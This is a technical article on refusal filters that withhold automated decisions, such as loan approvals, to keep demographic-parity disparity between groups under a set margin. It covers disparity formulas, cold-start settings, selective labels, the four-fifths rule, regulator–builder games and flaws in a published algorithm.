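# Refusing queries at inference time to keep group disparity under a bound

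## What a refusal filter does and where it came from

A refusal filter is added after an automated decision system and withholds a decision when giving it would push the gap between demographic groups past a set limit. It comes from algorithmic fairness, the field that studies how automated decisions on loans, jobs or bail differ between groups and how to narrow those differences. The filter leaves the model itself unchanged. Most people receive the model's decision, some receive none, and the limit applies to the decisions that are given.

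In an invented example, a lender limits the gap between the approval rates of two groups of applicants, A and B, to 10 percentage points. Its model has approved 61 of 102 applicants from group A (59.8%) and 50 of 100 from group B (50%), a gap of 9.8 points. The model then approves another applicant from group A. Releasing that approval would bring group A to 62 out of 103 (60.2%) and widen the gap to 10.2 points, so the filter withholds it and the applicant gets no decision. The filter would have released a denial for the same applicant, because a denial lowers group A's approval rate. It would also withhold a denial for the next applicant from group B, since that would leave group B with 50 approvals out of 101 and widen the gap to 10.3 points.

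### The terms

Each request for a decision about one person is a query, and the characteristic that defines the groups, such as race or gender, is the sensitive attribute. Demographic parity is the requirement that each outcome go to every group at similar rates. So far one paper has built exactly this kind of filter and tested it. In it, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, define the disparity for a group z and an outcome k as

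Γ(z, k) = P(outcome k, given group z) − P(outcome k, given any other group).

The ideal disparity is zero. The margin γ is the largest disparity allowed, and this version of demographic parity holds when Γ(z, k) is at most γ for every group and every outcome. The lender's γ is 0.10. Denials count as outcomes, as approvals do, so a denial in group B could break the limit. The formula does not depend on who would have repaid the loan.

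A refusal means that the system gives no decision, whereas a denial is a decision. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), defines a model that can refuse as a function that outputs either an ordinary prediction or a special symbol, ∅, for no prediction. A denial is added to the lender's record, but in the algorithm of Yaghini and colleagues a refusal leaves the record as it was before the query. A bank that "rejects" an application has denied it, while in the machine-learning literature a model that "rejects" a case has left it undecided, which is what "refusal" always means here.

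Coverage is the share of queries that get a decision, and a tighter margin generally lowers it. Yaghini and colleagues measured this on a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, with race as the sensitive attribute. At a margin of 0.05, their system answered 84% of queries. Loosening the margin to 0.10, with the same privacy protection for the training data, raised coverage to as much as 89% and improved accuracy by 1.5%. These figures depend on how far apart the groups were to begin with, so a lender can't use them to predict its own results.

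The margin applies only to the answers given, so the answered rate must be distinguished from the asked rate. The answered rate is the share of positive decisions among people who got a decision, and the asked rate is the share among everyone who asked. Suppose 100 people apply from each group and the model would approve 60 from group A and 50 from group B. A filter with a 5-point margin refuses to answer only 12 of the group A applicants the model would approve. Group A's answered rate is then 48 out of 88, or 54.5%, which is within 5 points of group B's 50%. Its asked rate is 48%, which is below group B's. Which group is worse off depends on what happens to the 12 applicants after the refusal.

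### Where the filter sits, and what it needs

Methods for addressing unfairness in a machine-learning system can act on the training data (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) or the outputs (post-processing). Software libraries such as Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.mitigation* sort their methods under these headings.

Some methods change the data before any model is trained. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from records that already contain unlawful discrimination and look for a classifier that does not repeat it. One common technique gives each combination of group and label its own weight so that, for instance, past approvals of women count for more. Other methods change the training objective. A second method from Yaghini and colleagues adds the disparity, multiplied by a chosen weight, to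 the quantity that training minimises. This weight does not set a bound on the disparity, and the designer learns how large the disparity is only after training.

Post-processing leaves the data and the training unchanged. The textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms* defines it as adjusting an existing model through its predictions or learned parameters. A refusal filter is a rather minimal case, since it alters neither the predictions nor the parameters and only controls which predictions are released.

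Acting this late has practical advantages. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* that the two earlier approaches require an organisation to reprocess its data or classifier to address a different sensitive attribute. Yaghini and colleagues act late because their models carry deliberate random noise, which protects the privacy of people in the training data but flips some predictions. A model can therefore show disparity even if its dataset has none. A check at the last stage catches this because it works on the model's actual predictions. It should also catch disparity caused by other late changes, such as a shift in who applies, although their experiments were about the noise.

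For each query, the filter needs the person's group, the model's output, and a record of how many people in each group have received each outcome. It doesn't need the model's confidence or access to its internals. It also doesn't need the right answer, which for a loan might take years to emerge, because demographic parity compares only the decisions.

Knowing the group is the most awkward of these requirements. Kamiran and colleagues hold that when the only available data are discriminatory, effective control requires knowing group membership. In the same paper, they write that the law bars using sensitive attributes in learning and prediction. A filter that checks someone's race before releasing a prediction comes close to breaking that rule, even if race was never an input to the model.

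The record is also weak at first because it starts empty. Yaghini and colleagues therefore let every decision through until each group has a minimum number of answers. They call this phase the cold start, and the filter does not enforce the margin during it.

### The reject option and its double meaning

Withholding a prediction is a much older idea than algorithmic fairness research. Schreuder and Chzhen, in *Classification with Abstention but Without Disparities*, trace this "reject option" to two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970. The later one, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives an optimum rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify. The system computes the probability of each possible class and gives no answer if the highest is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a character reader that assigns a probability of 55% to "B" and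 45% to "8" leaves the character unread. Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more characters unread. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule reaches the same error rate with fewer rejections.

Later work on abstention, the general term for withholding a prediction, mostly kept the aim of avoiding mistakes. Hendrickx and colleagues identify two reasons to abstain, neither of which involves the person's group. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart for the case at hand. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike anything in the training data.

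Abstaining when a model is uncertain, as Chow's rule does, doesn't by itself control disparity between groups. A model can be 95% sure of every decision while approving 60% of one group and 50% of another, and a rule like Chow's would then withhold nothing. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), abstaining on uncertain cases lowered the error rate but did not make predictions more balanced between groups, and methods that never abstained performed best on five of the six fairness metrics reported. Schreuder and Chzhen also cite 2020 work by Jones and colleagues in which careless abstention amplified disparities already in the data.

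The name took on its second meaning in 2012, when Kamiran, Karim and Zhang used it for a fairness method that refuses nobody. They reasoned that bias mostly affects borderline cases, where a small push changes the result. Their method identifies those uncertain cases much as Chow's rule would, then decides them by group, favourably for the disadvantaged group and unfavourably for the other. In the 2018 extension, Kamiran and colleagues link the two ideas by writing that discarding an uncertain label "provides an opportunity for relabeling the instance". Here "rejected" applies to the model's first answer, and the person still gets a decision, possibly the opposite one.

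Refusing people for the sake of fairness, with no replacement decision, came a few years later. It was already known that several natural measures of error, such as the share of harmless people wrongly flagged and the share of flagged people who really are risky, cannot in general all be equal across groups at once. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) showed that all four measures they studied can be equal among the people who get a decision, if the system may defer some cases to another process. Unlike in Chow's approach, the deferred cases can include ones in which the system has high confidence. On risk scores for criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, they reached this equality in three ways: by deferring only white defendants, only Black defendants, or the same fraction of each. Equality among the decided cases therefore does not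 determine which group's cases are deferred. Canetti and colleagues add that it guarantees nothing about the whole process, which includes whoever decides the deferred cases.

In 2021 Schreuder and Chzhen applied the idea to demographic parity. In their method, the operator sets in advance what share of each group gets an answer. The algorithm then finds the most accurate classifier that meets those shares and gives positive decisions at equal rates across groups among the people answered. This is close to the lender's filter, but the rule is fixed before the first applicant arrives and doesn't account for the decisions that follow. Canetti and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption that classifiers have no memory of earlier cases.

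The filter of Yaghini and colleagues uses running counts of past decisions. They started with a privacy technique that already refused queries whose answers would reveal too much about the training data, and added disparity as a second ground for refusal. They applied this check when labelling data for a new model, and a matching check when that model answered queries. Because the counts change, two people with identical applications and the same group can get different results. A lender might approve one in the morning and give the other no answer in the afternoon because of the decisions made in between. Chow's rule, with a fixed model and threshold, would treat them the same way.

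Anyone who searches a fairness library for "reject option" today will most likely find the 2012 method. In AIF360, a widely used open-source toolkit, the documentation for `RejectOptionClassifier` has the word "rejected" in quotation marks and describes such cases as "assigned according to their group". The class returns a label for every person. In the source code of an older version of AIF360, the method swaps labels inside the uncertain band and has no output for "no decision". Holistic AI's source code for *reject_option_classification* does the same. The `margin` parameter in AIF360, which defaults to 0.1, is half the width of the band of uncertain scores, not a 10-point limit on disparity.

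Explanatory pages can mix the two meanings as well. The Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification* describes the reassigning method, then warns that it "may reject too many instances", and lists the survey on abstention next to the AIF360 documentation as further reading. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) does combine both methods, in a classifier that can keep its prediction, change it or abstain, partly by comparing the prediction with past decisions about similar people. The quickest way to identify a refusal filter is to check whether the tool can leave a person without a label.

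## Choosing the disparity measure and the margin

The lender in the earlier example had two groups of applicants, so there was only one gap to limit. With three or more groups, someone has to decide which rates to compare, and that choice affects how strict a given margin is. Yaghini and colleagues tried three formulas before choosing the one in their filter. In each, z is a group, k is an outcome and P is the share of people who receive that outcome.

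The first formula takes the largest gap between the group and any other single group:

Γ(z, k) = max over z′ of | P(k, given z) − P(k, given z′) |

The second compares the group with the whole population, which includes the group itself:

Γ(z, k) = P(k, given z) − P(k)

The third, already given as the filter's definition of disparity, compares the group with everyone outside it:

Γ(z, k) = P(k, given z) − P(k, given not z)

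Suppose a lender has three equally large groups of applicants and approves 60% of group A, 50% of group B and 45% of group C. For group A, the first formula gives a disparity of 15 points, the second 8.3 and the third 12.5. These decisions satisfy a 10-point margin only under the second formula.

The second formula is always the most lenient, because the gap between a group with a share p of the applicants and the whole population is (1 − p) times the group's gap to everyone else. For a group with 80% of the applicants, a 10-point gap to everyone else is only a 2-point gap to the whole population. The third formula can't exceed the largest gap between two groups, because "everyone else" is an average of the other groups. With only two groups, the first and third formulas give the same limit.

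The third formula therefore allows the gap between some pairs of groups to exceed γ. With two possible outcomes, the gap between groups that make up shares p and q of the applicants can reach γ × (2 − p − q). If γ is 10 points, the gap can reach 16 points between two of five equal groups, and almost 20 between two very small groups. An operator who wants γ to cap the gap between any two groups needs the first formula.

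### Why every outcome has a limit

Demographic parity usually compares how often each group gets a desirable outcome, such as a loan. Many prediction tasks have no such outcome. Yaghini and colleagues' experiments included predicting gender from a face and recognising coloured digits, and it makes little sense to call "female" or "7" the desirable answer. They therefore require the model to predict every class at similar rates across groups.

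The third formula has no absolute-value bars, so it limits how much more often a group gets an outcome than other groups do, but not how much less often. With two outcomes, limiting every class covers both directions, because a shortfall in approvals is an equally large excess of denials, which the limit on denials restricts.

The lack of absolute-value bars in the third formula can matter when there are three outcomes. Suppose a system approves, denies or sends to a specialist the applications of ten equally large groups. One group is approved 20 percentage points less often than the rest and gets each of the other two outcomes 10 points more often. None of its gaps exceeds 10 points in the direction the formula checks, and every other group's approval rate is only 2.2 points above the average of those outside it. The system therefore satisfies a margin of 0.10 despite the 20-point shortfall.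 With absolute-value bars, the formula would count that shortfall as a violation.

### The test on 2,000 queries

To compare the formulas, Yaghini and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial queries with two classes and three groups, and ran a filter on them with each formula. The counts below are as published, and the gaps and percentages are calculated from them.

| Comparison | Largest gap before filtering | Queries answered | Coverage |
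|---|---|---|---|
| Any two groups | 11.0 points | 1,661 | 83% |
| Group and whole population | 6.4 points | 1,832 | 92% |
| Group and everyone outside it | 9.2 points | 1,772 stated, 1,722 by adding the cells | 89% or 86% |

The third total, 1,772 answered queries, is an error, since the six cells in the paper's table add up to 1,722. The ranking of the formulas is the same with either total.

The cells are probably right and the total wrong. The paper gives no margin for this test, but in all three tables the answered queries end up with a disparity of 0.8 to 0.9 points under the formula in use, which would fit a margin of 0.01. Adding the missing 50 queries to any one cell of the third table would raise its disparity to at least 2.7 points. (Under every formula, the refusals covered both classes and all three groups.)

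Yaghini and colleagues chose the third formula as a compromise. They worried that a strict measure would mean refusing most queries and that a lenient one would leave the constraint unenforced. They also objected to the second formula because a group that supplies most of the data has too much influence on the overall rate it is compared with.

The objection about the dominant group is the stronger reason, because no choice of γ stops a large group from being compared mostly with itself. An operator who finds the first formula too strict, however, can keep it and loosen the margin by changing γ.

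### Which groups, and over what period

The operator must also decide how finely to divide people into groups. *Fairness in AI* (Giannopoulos, Psalla et al., 2024) describes a promotion system that looks fair by gender and by race, yet disadvantages non-Caucasian men and Caucasian women. A filter detects this only if it counts each combination of gender and race separately. It needs longer to build up a usable record for these smaller groups, and the paper notes that findings about them are less certain.

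The period over which decisions are counted also matters. In the algorithm of Yaghini and colleagues, the counts start at launch and never reset, so each new decision moves the rates less than the one before, and the filter reacts more slowly as it ages. Suppose the lender has given 10,000 decisions to each of two groups, with 50% approved in both, and a model update then raises group A's approval rate to 70%. With a 10-point margin, the filter would release about 10,000 more decisions for group A before refusing any. Conversely, if the early decisions were unfair, the filter can refuse today's applicants to make up for decisions that other people received long ago.

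A moving window reacts faster. If the lender counted only the latest 1,000 decisions in each group, refusals would begin about 500 decisions after the update. The filter would have to store those decisions in order, since totals don't show which one to drop. If the window is measured in days, old decisions leave it as time passes, so the gap can exceed the margin overnight with no new decision for the filter to refuse.

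Fixed periods, such as quarters, are simpler to audit because the report covers exactly the decisions that the filter counted. But the record is cleared at the start of each quarter, which causes another cold start. Research on enforcing fairness by changing decisions has also used periods. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes enforcers recomputed every T steps, and *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) describes earlier enforcers with guarantees at predefined intervals.

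Short periods also make chance differences look like unfairness. If a model approves half of each of two groups in the long run, a sample of 100 decisions per group will still show a gap above 10 percentage points about one time in six. With 1,000 per group, this practically never happens. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the US employment guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) point to evidence from "a longer period of time" or from similar use elsewhere. A lender with few applicants from one group may have to accept a long window, a loose margin or refusals caused by noise.

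### Why equal opportunity is harder to enforce live

Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people whose true outcome is good, such as those who would repay a loan. Giannopoulos and colleagues give an example in which 10 male and 6 female applicants are suited to a job. If the employer hires 5 of those men, equal opportunity requires it to hire 3 of those women, regardless of how many unsuitable applicants are in each group.

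A filter can't apply this rule when an application arrives, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant would repay. An approved applicant may take years to repay or default, and the lender never learns whether a denied applicant would have repaid. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels, because the lender's decision determines which ones become known.

Equal opportunity can't be checked using only the people whose outcomes are known. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap measured among accepted people is always zero. Suppose each of two groups contains 100 people who would repay, and a lender approves 80 of them in group A and 40 in group B. The true gap is 40 percentage points. But among accepted people who repaid, the approval rate is 100% in both groups, because all of them were approved.

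The lender could instead predict the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those predictions distort the measured rate. For each group,

measured rate = true rate × (1 − r × e / s)

where r is the share of the group that the lender denies, e is the average error of the predictions for denied people (predicted minus true), and s is the share of the whole group recorded as good once predictions have filled the gaps.

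Suppose group B in the example has 200 applicants and the lender approves only the 40 mentioned above. Of the 160 it denies, 60 would have repaid, but the predictor estimates that only 20 would. The lender therefore calculates an approval rate of 67% among good applicants (40 of 60), when the true rate is 40% (40 of 100). If the predictions for group A are accurate, the 40-point gap between the groups appears to be only 13 points. Repayment data can't reveal this error because the denied applicants never got loans.

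Valdrighi and colleagues also derive conditions under which limiting the measured gap does guarantee a limit on the true one. For two related measures, including equal accuracy across groups, guaranteeing a true gap of at most 10 points requires that the measured gap and the difference in prediction bias each be at most 5 points. For equal opportunity, the requirements become stricter as the prediction bias grows. The bias has to be estimated from people accepted in the past, with more weight on those who resemble the people now being denied. That works poorly if the lender has accepted hardly anyone like them, so the proposed algorithm encourages some exploratory approvals. In partly simulated environments, it performed about as well as a system that could see every true outcome.

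A refusal filter would increase the amount of missing data, because someone who gets no decision usually gets no loan and so produces no repayment record. An equal-opportunity filter seems practical only where everyone's true outcome becomes known quickly, whatever the system decided.

Conditional statistical parity, which Giannopoulos and colleagues also explain, is a partial alternative. It requires equal rates among people who share some legitimate characteristic. For example, a lender could compare approval rates only among applicants in the same income band. The lender knows the income band when the application arrives, so a filter could enforce this live, with separate counts for each band. But the lender still wouldn't know from the bands who would repay, and someone has to defend the choice of characteristic.

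### The four-fifths rule as a reference point

No formula supplies the value of γ. Many developers of fairness methods look to the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, which Raghavan and Kim (2026) describe as a test of the ratio between selection rates. If an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the ratio is 74%. Because this is below 80%, the rule indicates a disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether intentionally or not. The rule comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, according to Prevue HR's *Adverse Impact and the Four-Fifths Rule*.

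The rule doesn't translate into a single γ, because it limits a ratio and γ limits a difference. The difference it allows is a fifth of the highest rate:

| Highest selection rate | Lowest rate the rule accepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 18 points |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points |

A margin of 0.10 matches the four-fifths rule only when the highest group selection rate is 50%. If the highest rate were 20%, the same margin would allow another group a rate of 10%, half as high. The filter of Yaghini and colleagues also limits disparity in denials, which the rule doesn't cover. An operator who wants to apply the rule could build a filter that checks the ratio of selection rates directly, using the same counts.

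Meeting the ratio does not guarantee compliance. Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt too. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The opinion lacks the force of law and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also moved to rescind parts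 of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027, but the commission had not issued a final rule when the article appeared.

The objection applies directly to refusal filters, which use a person's group to decide whether to release a decision. An American employer that chose γ to satisfy the four-fifths rule would be relying on a standard the federal government now criticizes for encouraging employers to use group membership in this way.

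### Reading the margin off a trade-off curve

Yaghini and colleagues would rather have a regulator choose γ after seeing the tradeoffs at each value, and they compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency setting emission limits. Someone trains many models with different margins and privacy budgets, then keeps the Pareto frontier, which is the set of models that no other model beats on one objective without doing worse on another. The regulator can then see how much coverage and accuracy a looser margin would add, and decide whether the gain justifies the larger gap between groups. Yaghini and colleagues argue that this decision takes no expertise in machine learning and should not fall to engineers.

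The curve shows the trade-off involved in setting a margin, but not whether that trade-off is acceptable. Giannopoulos and colleagues take a similar view of the choice of fairness definition, which they would leave to domain experts working with supervisory authorities.

Missing outcomes also affect the curve, because measuring accuracy requires true outcomes even if the regulator uses demographic parity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can be learned about the frontier when only some outcomes are observed. A lender mainly observes outcomes for people it approved, so a curve drawn from its records could misstate how much a tighter margin reduces accuracy.

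A regulator may also lack the company's data. Yaghini and colleagues found very similar frontiers on two sets of face photographs, UTKFace and FairFace, with the same task and sensitive attribute. They concluded that a regulator could use a substitute dataset if the task was close enough, but their evidence comes from this single pair of datasets. Frontiers for other tasks had different shapes.

### When the builder responds to the regulator

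A company that loses accuracy or coverage under a tight margin has a reason to break it. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, model this as a repeated game between a model builder, a fairness regulator and a privacy regulator. In the usual version, the regulators first announce γ and the privacy budget ε. The builder then trains a model, the regulators measure it, and each charges a penalty proportional to the amount by which it exceeds their limit. (They describe γ as the largest gap between any two groups, but the formula in their appendix compares each group with everyone outside it. With the five racial groups in UTKFace, these are different limits.)

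For models with a refusal filter, the builder's loss counts both accuracy and coverage. Leaving out the privacy penalty, it is

loss = −(0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × coverage) + 0.3 × C × excess disparity

where C is the size of the regulator's penalty. The last 0.3 is an estimate of how strongly the penalty affects the builder, and is separate from the weight on coverage. With these weights, the builder would give up 2.3 points of coverage for one point of accuracy.

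Suppose, using figures from the 2023 paper, that the regulator sets γ at 0.05 and the builder considers using 0.10, which would raise coverage by 5 points and accuracy by about 1.5 points. The weighted gain is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.015, or 0.0255. If C is 1, the penalty is 0.015, so the builder does better to break the limit. If C is 3, the penalty is 0.045, so the builder does better to comply.

The simulations showed the same pattern. Without penalties, every game ended with the builder violating the fairness or the privacy limit. With C at 1, many games exceeded the disparity limit by about 6 points, for a similar gain in coverage. Raising C to 3 eliminated the fairness violations without affecting accuracy, but smaller penalties had allowed up to 8% more coverage, so the builder was complying partly by refusing more people. Neither regulator's loss includes coverage, and the loss function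 treats all refusals alike, so no player does worse if they fall mainly on one group.

The results also depended on whether the builder or the regulators moved first. When the builder released a model before the regulators had set their limits, the model was on average 5 points more accurate and the share of queries it answered was 5 points higher. But disparity was 0.02 higher and the privacy budget was larger by 4, a considerable loss of privacy. Yaghini and colleagues advise regulators to announce their limits first.

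One of their simulations undercuts the earlier conclusion about substitute data. The regulators used FairFace and the builder used UTKFace, the two datasets whose frontiers had looked so similar. At the privacy budget in use, models trained on FairFace stayed within the regulator's disparity limit however loose the margin. The regulator therefore found no violation and charged no penalty, while the builder kept loosening its margin and exceeded the limit on UTKFace. The risk is greatest when γ is close to the largest disparity the regulator's data can produce. A regulator with access to the filter's counts could instead check the builder's actual decisions against the limit.

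## Building the filter from running counts

Once the operator has chosen a disparity measure and a margin, the filter takes only a few lines of code. Yaghini and colleagues built theirs to run after a model trained with FairPATE, their method for private training, but the same code would work after any model.

Between queries, the filter stores only a table of counts. The entry m(z, k) is the number of people in group z who have received outcome k, so a lender with two groups and two outcomes needs four entries. According to *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023), the fairness of a series of decisions always depends on its history, so a system that enforces it needs some memory. That memory can be very small for demographic parity, which *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) tracks between two groups with four counters, treating histories with the same counters as interchangeable.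 The filter therefore doesn't need a list of who applied or when.

### The algorithm

Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, in *Learning to Walk Impartially on the Pareto Frontier*, a workshop talk, print the filter line by line. When the model predicts outcome k for someone in group z, the filter does the following:

1. It adds up the answers already given to group z. If there are fewer than M, it adds 1 to m(z, k) and releases the decision. This is the cold start.
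2. Otherwise, it calculates the disparity that would result from releasing the decision.
3. If this tentative disparity is below γ, it adds 1 to m(z, k) and releases the decision.
4. If not, it gives no answer and leaves the table unchanged.

The comparison with γ is

(m(z, k) + 1) / (n(z) + 1) − m(not z, k) / n(not z) < γ

where n(z) is the number of answers given to group z so far, and "not z" means all the other groups added together. The first fraction is the rate at which group z would receive outcome k if the filter released this decision. The current applicant adds 1 to the top, as one more person with outcome k, and 1 to the bottom, as one more person with an answer. The second fraction is the rate for everyone else, which this decision doesn't affect.

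### An example with M = 50 and a 10-point margin

Suppose a lender sets M to 50 and γ to 0.10, and the cold start ends with these counts:

| Group | Approved | Denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The approval rates are 60% and 40%, so the gap is already twice the margin. The next query can be one of four kinds:

| Model's decision | Tentative disparity | Filter |
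|---|---|---|
| Approve someone in group A | 31/51 − 20/50 = 0.208 | Refuses |
| Deny someone in group A | 21/51 − 30/50 = −0.188 | Releases |
| Approve someone in group B | 21/51 − 30/50 = −0.188 | Releases |
| Deny someone in group B | 31/51 − 20/50 = 0.208 | Refuses |

The filter releases only the decisions that narrow the gap. After five denials in group A and five approvals in group B, group A has 30 approvals out of 55 and group B has 25 out of 55. Another approval in group A would make the gap 31/56 − 25/55 = 0.099, which is just under the margin, so the filter releases it.

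Reaching that point takes about 25 queries if the groups apply equally often and the model keeps approving 60% of group A and 40% of group B. At those rates, it takes 12.5 applicants from group A to produce five denials and 12.5 from group B to produce five approvals. The other 15 people get no answer. Half of them are group A applicants the model approved, and half are group B applicants it denied.

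After the approval in group A, the gap is 9.9 points. A second approval there would widen it to 10.7, so the filter refuses it unless another denial in group A or approval in group B comes first. *Energy Shields for Fairness* reports similar behaviour in systems that change decisions to enforce fairness, where those that intervened only at the limit kept the disparity close to it. If the model's own gap is wider than γ, the operator should expect a gap of about γ in the released decisions, and refusals for as long as the model's gap stays wider than γ.

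### How large M should be

According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, nobody can expect group fairness in only a few decisions. The published settings table for the FairPATE experiments doesn't include M, but some arithmetic narrows the choice of value.

If M is too small, the filter can end up refusing every query permanently. For the next applicant from a group with n answers, the tentative disparities for an approval and for a denial add up to 1/(n + 1). In the example above, 0.208 and −0.188 add up to 0.020, or 1/51. At least one of the two is no more than half that sum, so the filter can always release one of the outcomes if M is at least 1/(2γ). Suppose instead that γ is 0.01, M is 40, and the cold start ends with 20 approvals out of 40 in both groups. Any further answer would create a gap of 1.2 points, so the filter refuses everyone. Because refusals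 don't change the counts, it never gives another answer. Yaghini and colleagues observed the extreme case, a margin of zero, where the number of answered queries fell sharply because the filter could release nothing once the gap had closed.

Preventing refusals due to chance requires a much larger M. If both groups' true approval rates are near 50%, the standard error of the gap after n answers per group is √(1/(2n)), which is 10 points when n is 50. A model that treats both groups identically would end a cold start of 50 answers per group with a gap above 10 points about 27% of the time.

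The usual remedy is to wait until the confidence interval is narrow enough. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) derives intervals for fairness measures whose width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the width takes four times as many people. For a 95% interval that extends no more than γ to either side, M has to be about 1.92/γ²:

| Margin | M that rules out locking | M for a 95% interval of ±γ |
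|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 190 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 770 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 19,200 |

The last column applies to a single check, but the filter checks at every query. *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a method with a small chance of error at each moment will almost surely be wrong at some point if it runs forever. A bound that holds at all times at once is a stronger guarantee than one that holds at each moment separately. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) provides monitoring algorithms for both kinds of bound, and their error bounds tighten as decisions accumulate.

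How much of this matters depends on what γ is meant to limit. If it limits only the decisions released, the counts give the exact gap, and M only prevents locking and pointless refusals. If a regulator wants to know the model's underlying tendency, the counts only estimate it, and after the cold start the estimate is biased because the filter has withheld some outcomes and not others. A second table that counts every decision the model makes, including those the filter withholds, would fix the bias with almost no overhead.

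### No limit during the cold start

Raising M exempts more answers from the margin, which doesn't apply to the first M answers for each group. With five groups and an M of 50, the filter exempts 250 answers. That would be a sixth of the 1,500 unlabelled photographs that Yaghini and colleagues had for the labelling stage of their UTKFace experiments. In some of their runs with little privacy budget, the filter answered too few queries to leave the cold start, so it never refused a query on fairness grounds, and the same could happen to a small lender.

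A long cold start also leads to more refusals afterwards. Suppose the rates in the example had continued for 500 answers per group instead of 50. The filter would then need 46 denials in group A and 46 approvals in group B before it could release another approval in group A. That would take about 230 queries, of which it would refuse about 138, compared with 15 out of 25 in the original example.

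An operator can shorten the cold start by running the model on past applications before launch and entering the results in the table. The filter can then refuse queries from the first day. But the counts would include decisions that nobody received, so the gap among actual applicants could exceed γ until those applicants outnumbered the old cases.

A margin that starts wide and tightens avoids the sudden switch from no limit to a strict one. The framework in *Algorithmic Fairness* already allows a different target at every step. With n answers per group, the lender could use

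γ + 1.96 × √(1/(2n))

which is 0.30 after 50 answers and 0.15 after 800. A 40-point gap would trigger refusals after about 21 answers per group, and a 20-point gap only after about 190. This seems better than a fixed M for most purposes, since it reacts early to a large disparity and gives a small one time to prove real. The cost is that the limit stays looser than γ for a long time.

### Whom the filter compares with whom

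The paper's text and its printed code end the cold start at different points. In the text, the filter releases everything until each group has M answers, but the code checks only the current applicant's group.

The difference matters when one group is rare. Suppose group A has 30 approvals out of 50 and group B has only three answers. If one of those three was an approval, the next approval in group A has a tentative disparity of 0.27 and the filter refuses it. If two were approvals, the tentative disparity is −0.06 and the filter releases it. A single decision in group B would therefore determine whether the filter releases approvals in group A.

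If the first 50 applicants all come from group A, the second fraction in the formula is 0/0. Some programs would stop with an error. Others would return NaN ("not a number"). Any test of whether NaN is less than γ is false, so the filter would refuse everyone in group A, whatever the model decided, until someone from group B applied. Cano and colleagues set the disparity to zero when a group's rate is undefined, so in this case the filter would release the decision.

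Following the written description solves both problems but can greatly prolong the cold start. If the rarest group makes up 1% of applicants, it takes about 5,000 queries to give that group 50 answers, and until then the margin applies to nobody. A better rule would require M answers from the applicant's own group and M from all other groups combined, since the formula uses the rates for those two sets.

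A more serious fault appears with three or more groups. The code tests only the current applicant's group and outcome, but an approval in group A also raises the approval rate that other groups are compared with. Suppose groups A and C each have 50 approvals out of 100, and group B has 40 out of 100. Group B's denial rate is then 10 points above everyone else's, the most the definition allows. If the model approves someone in group A, the filter calculates 51/101 − 90/200 = 0.055 and releases the approval. It doesn't check group B's excess of denials, which rises to 10.2 points.

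The disparity can grow much larger. Suppose 100 more people apply from each of groups A and C, nobody applies from group B, and the model approves a steady 80%. Groups A and C both reach an approval rate of 65%. Each is only 8.3 points above everyone else, because most of the others belong to the other rising group. The filter has refused no one, yet group B's denial rate is now 25 points above the rest. The same fault can occur with two groups if there are three or more outcomes. With two groups and two outcomes, an excess of approvals in one group equals the excess of denials in the other, so one test is enough.

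To fix this, the filter should calculate what the disparity would be for every group and outcome if it released the decision. It should refuse if any of these values is above γ and higher than before. If it didn't also check for an increase, an existing violation would block even the decisions that reduce it. This stricter check refuses more people, some of them because of a gap between two groups they don't belong to.

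An operator that keeps the simple check should at least run a separate monitor. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) expresses fairness requirements in RTLola, a language for specifying checks on data streams. *FairMon* (2026) offers a shorter notation and live charts, and its developers connected it to an EU database of moderation decisions by large online platforms. Both monitors detect violations but do not change the decisions.

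### Keeping the counts current

*Algorithmic Fairness* includes a proof that the t-th decision can move a running average by at most 1/t, so an average computed from counts that never reset responds more slowly as decisions accumulate.

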